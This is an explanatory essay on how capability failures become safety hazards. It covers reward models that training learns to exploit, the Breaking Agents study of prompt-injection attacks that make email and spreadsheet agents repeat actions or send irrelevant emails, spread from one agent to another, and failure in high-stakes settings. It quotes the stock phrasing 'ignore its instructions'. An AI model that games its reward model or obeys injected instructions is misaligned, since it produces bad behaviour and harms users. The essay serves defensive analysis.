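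The argument starts from the claim that someone with moderate resources can exploit any current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task, including the helper models that score a chatbot's answers during training. Training a chatbot on these scores is in effect a long search for answers that score well. If a helper gives high scores to some bad answers, the search can find them without a human attacker, and the chatbot learns to produce them.

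A small invented example shows why average accuracy offers little protection here. Suppose a reward model scores 999 out of every 1,000 answers correctly but gives top marks to one bad answer. In a random sample, it would look 99.9% accurate. But if training generates n independent answers to a question and reinforces those with top marks, the probability that at least one of the overrated answers is among them is

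$$1-0.999^{\,n}$$

This is 9.5% for 100 answers and 63% for 1,000. Each time training reinforces such an answer, the chatbot becomes more likely to produce similar ones, so the flaw matters more as training continues.

Gleave and FAR.AI rate the risk for several alignment approaches by how able the main system is to exploit the helper and how much incentive it has to do so. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

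| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems that help people supervise difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating examples of good behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeatedly training a model to imitate a team of copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit a finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

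Most of the difference comes from what training rewards. Training a model to imitate examples doesn't reward it for fooling anyone, and an auditing tool doesn't produce a score that the main system is trained to raise. But if developers use the tool's results to decide which training runs to continue, they can still select, to some extent, for systems that fool it.

People can correct a reward model during training by rating the chatbot's newest answers. FAR.AI worries that the chatbot may find new flaws faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people as well. It suggests either making helpers more robust or designing alignment methods that still work when a helper fails. It prefers the second, because many researchers have worked on robustness for years with only modest progress.

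The argument is convincing about where a capability failure could do the most damage. A weakness in a reward model can shape the behaviour of every copy of the chatbot it trains, which is more serious than KataGo losing games. The argument also includes the important concession that a main system with good aims would not necessarily be dangerous just because someone could exploit it.

But the Go results support only the first step, that helpers probably have hidden flaws. A flaw's effect on the chatbot depends on which answers the flaw favours. A reward model that overrates long answers will produce a tedious chatbot, while one that overrates confident medical advice could produce a dangerous one. A developer could find out which kind of flaw a reward model has by training a model against it and having people examine the answers whose scores rise most. Counting the reward model's errors on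 a fixed test would not reveal the kind of flaw.

### Agents that get stuck

Agents that handle email or files can also do damage by malfunctioning. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to stop such agents from finishing their tasks, using instructions that were not obviously harmful. In one attack, they told the agent to ignore its instructions and repeat its last action many times. In the other, they told it to do something irrelevant, such as sending an email to a particular address.

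In most of the tests, a language model simulated more than 300 software tools across 144 tasks. The agents ran on models that are now long out of date.

| Model running the agent | Tasks failed without an attack | Tasks failed under the repetition attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 32.1% |
| Claude 2 | 10.5% | 88.1% |

Without an attack, Claude 2 was almost as reliable as GPT-4, but under attack it failed nearly three times as often as GPT-4. Misspellings and paraphrases, which target an agent's ability to understand text more than its tendency to follow instructions, barely raised the failure rate of any of the three models. The agents judged whether they had finished each task, and the researchers checked a random sample of those judgments by hand.

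Zhang and colleagues also built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for analysing spreadsheet files. Neither failed any of its test tasks without an attack, so the attacks caused all the failures below.

| Where the agent met the attacker's text | Repetition | Irrelevant action |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction to the email agent | 90% | 75% |
| User's instruction to the spreadsheet agent | 85% | 90% |
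| An email that the email agent read | 20% | 60% |
| A file that the spreadsheet agent read | 0% | 0% |
| A message from one email agent to another | 30% | 50% |
| Results from a spreadsheet agent to an email agent | 80% | 75% |

The paper's summary highlights failure rates above 80% in several settings. Most of these come from text in the user's own instruction, which an outsider usually can't alter. An outsider could easily send an email, but email attacks worked at most 60% of the time. False records in the agents' memory had no effect.

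The last two rows matter more for deployed systems because they show a malfunction spreading from one agent to another. The spreadsheet agent ignored attacks hidden in its files, but when the attacker controlled that agent directly, its output disrupted the email agent in most cases. A developer who tested the two agents separately might have missed this. In a larger network, one compromised agent could occupy many others with pointless work or make them all send spam.

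Zhang and colleagues then asked the underlying model whether each instruction could be harmful or break the rules. It flagged 84% of instructions containing directly harmful commands and all of those that tried to steal data, but none of the malfunction attacks. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since repeating an action breaks no rule, so they also asked whether the instruction was a deliberate attempt to cause a malfunction. The model then flagged 20% of the repetition attacks and still none of the attacks that triggered irrelevant actions, compared with 43% of the harmful commands and 69% of the attempts to steal data.

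Malfunction attacks were harder to detect from their wording, but they may be easier to contain. Agents usually have a step limit, and the repetition attack ends when the agent reaches it. A program that counts repeated actions could stop the agent sooner without analyzing the text. Irrelevant actions are harder to limit this way, since even one unwanted email may do damage.

The *OverThink* experiments showed that attacks can still make newer models waste resources. A company that pays for each word its agents generate then loses money even when every answer is correct.

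### What happens if the system only fails?

An attack that degrades a system's capability matters for safety when the resulting failure can cause harm, even if nobody uses the system to pursue a harmful aim. Whether harm follows when the system stops, stalls or gives wrong answers depends on where people use it and what they have in place for when it breaks.

| System | What happens if it only fails | Is the capability failure a hazard? |
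|---|---|---|
| Go program | Someone wins a game | No |
| Agent that sorts newsletters | Some newsletters go unread | No |
| The same agent sorting hospital referrals | Patients may wait too long for treatment | Yes, unless staff notice in time |
| Driving program | The car may stop in traffic or hit someone | Yes |
| Reward model | Another model may learn bad behaviour | Possibly, depending on which answers it overrates |

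The two email agents could run on the same model and get the same score under attack. Mikulik suggests in *2-D Robustness* that people might prefer a confused system to one that competently pursues the wrong goal. That makes sense for the newsletters, but much less for a car on a motorway, where a confused system can kill people too.

When a capability failure is harmless, the developer still needs a separate safety test, since an attacker might be able to make a newsletter agent forward its user's private messages. When the failure is hazardous, a capability attack can test the hazard directly, as long as the tester records how the system failed as well as how often. For example, a hospital would need to know whether its agent delayed a referral by an hour or deleted it.
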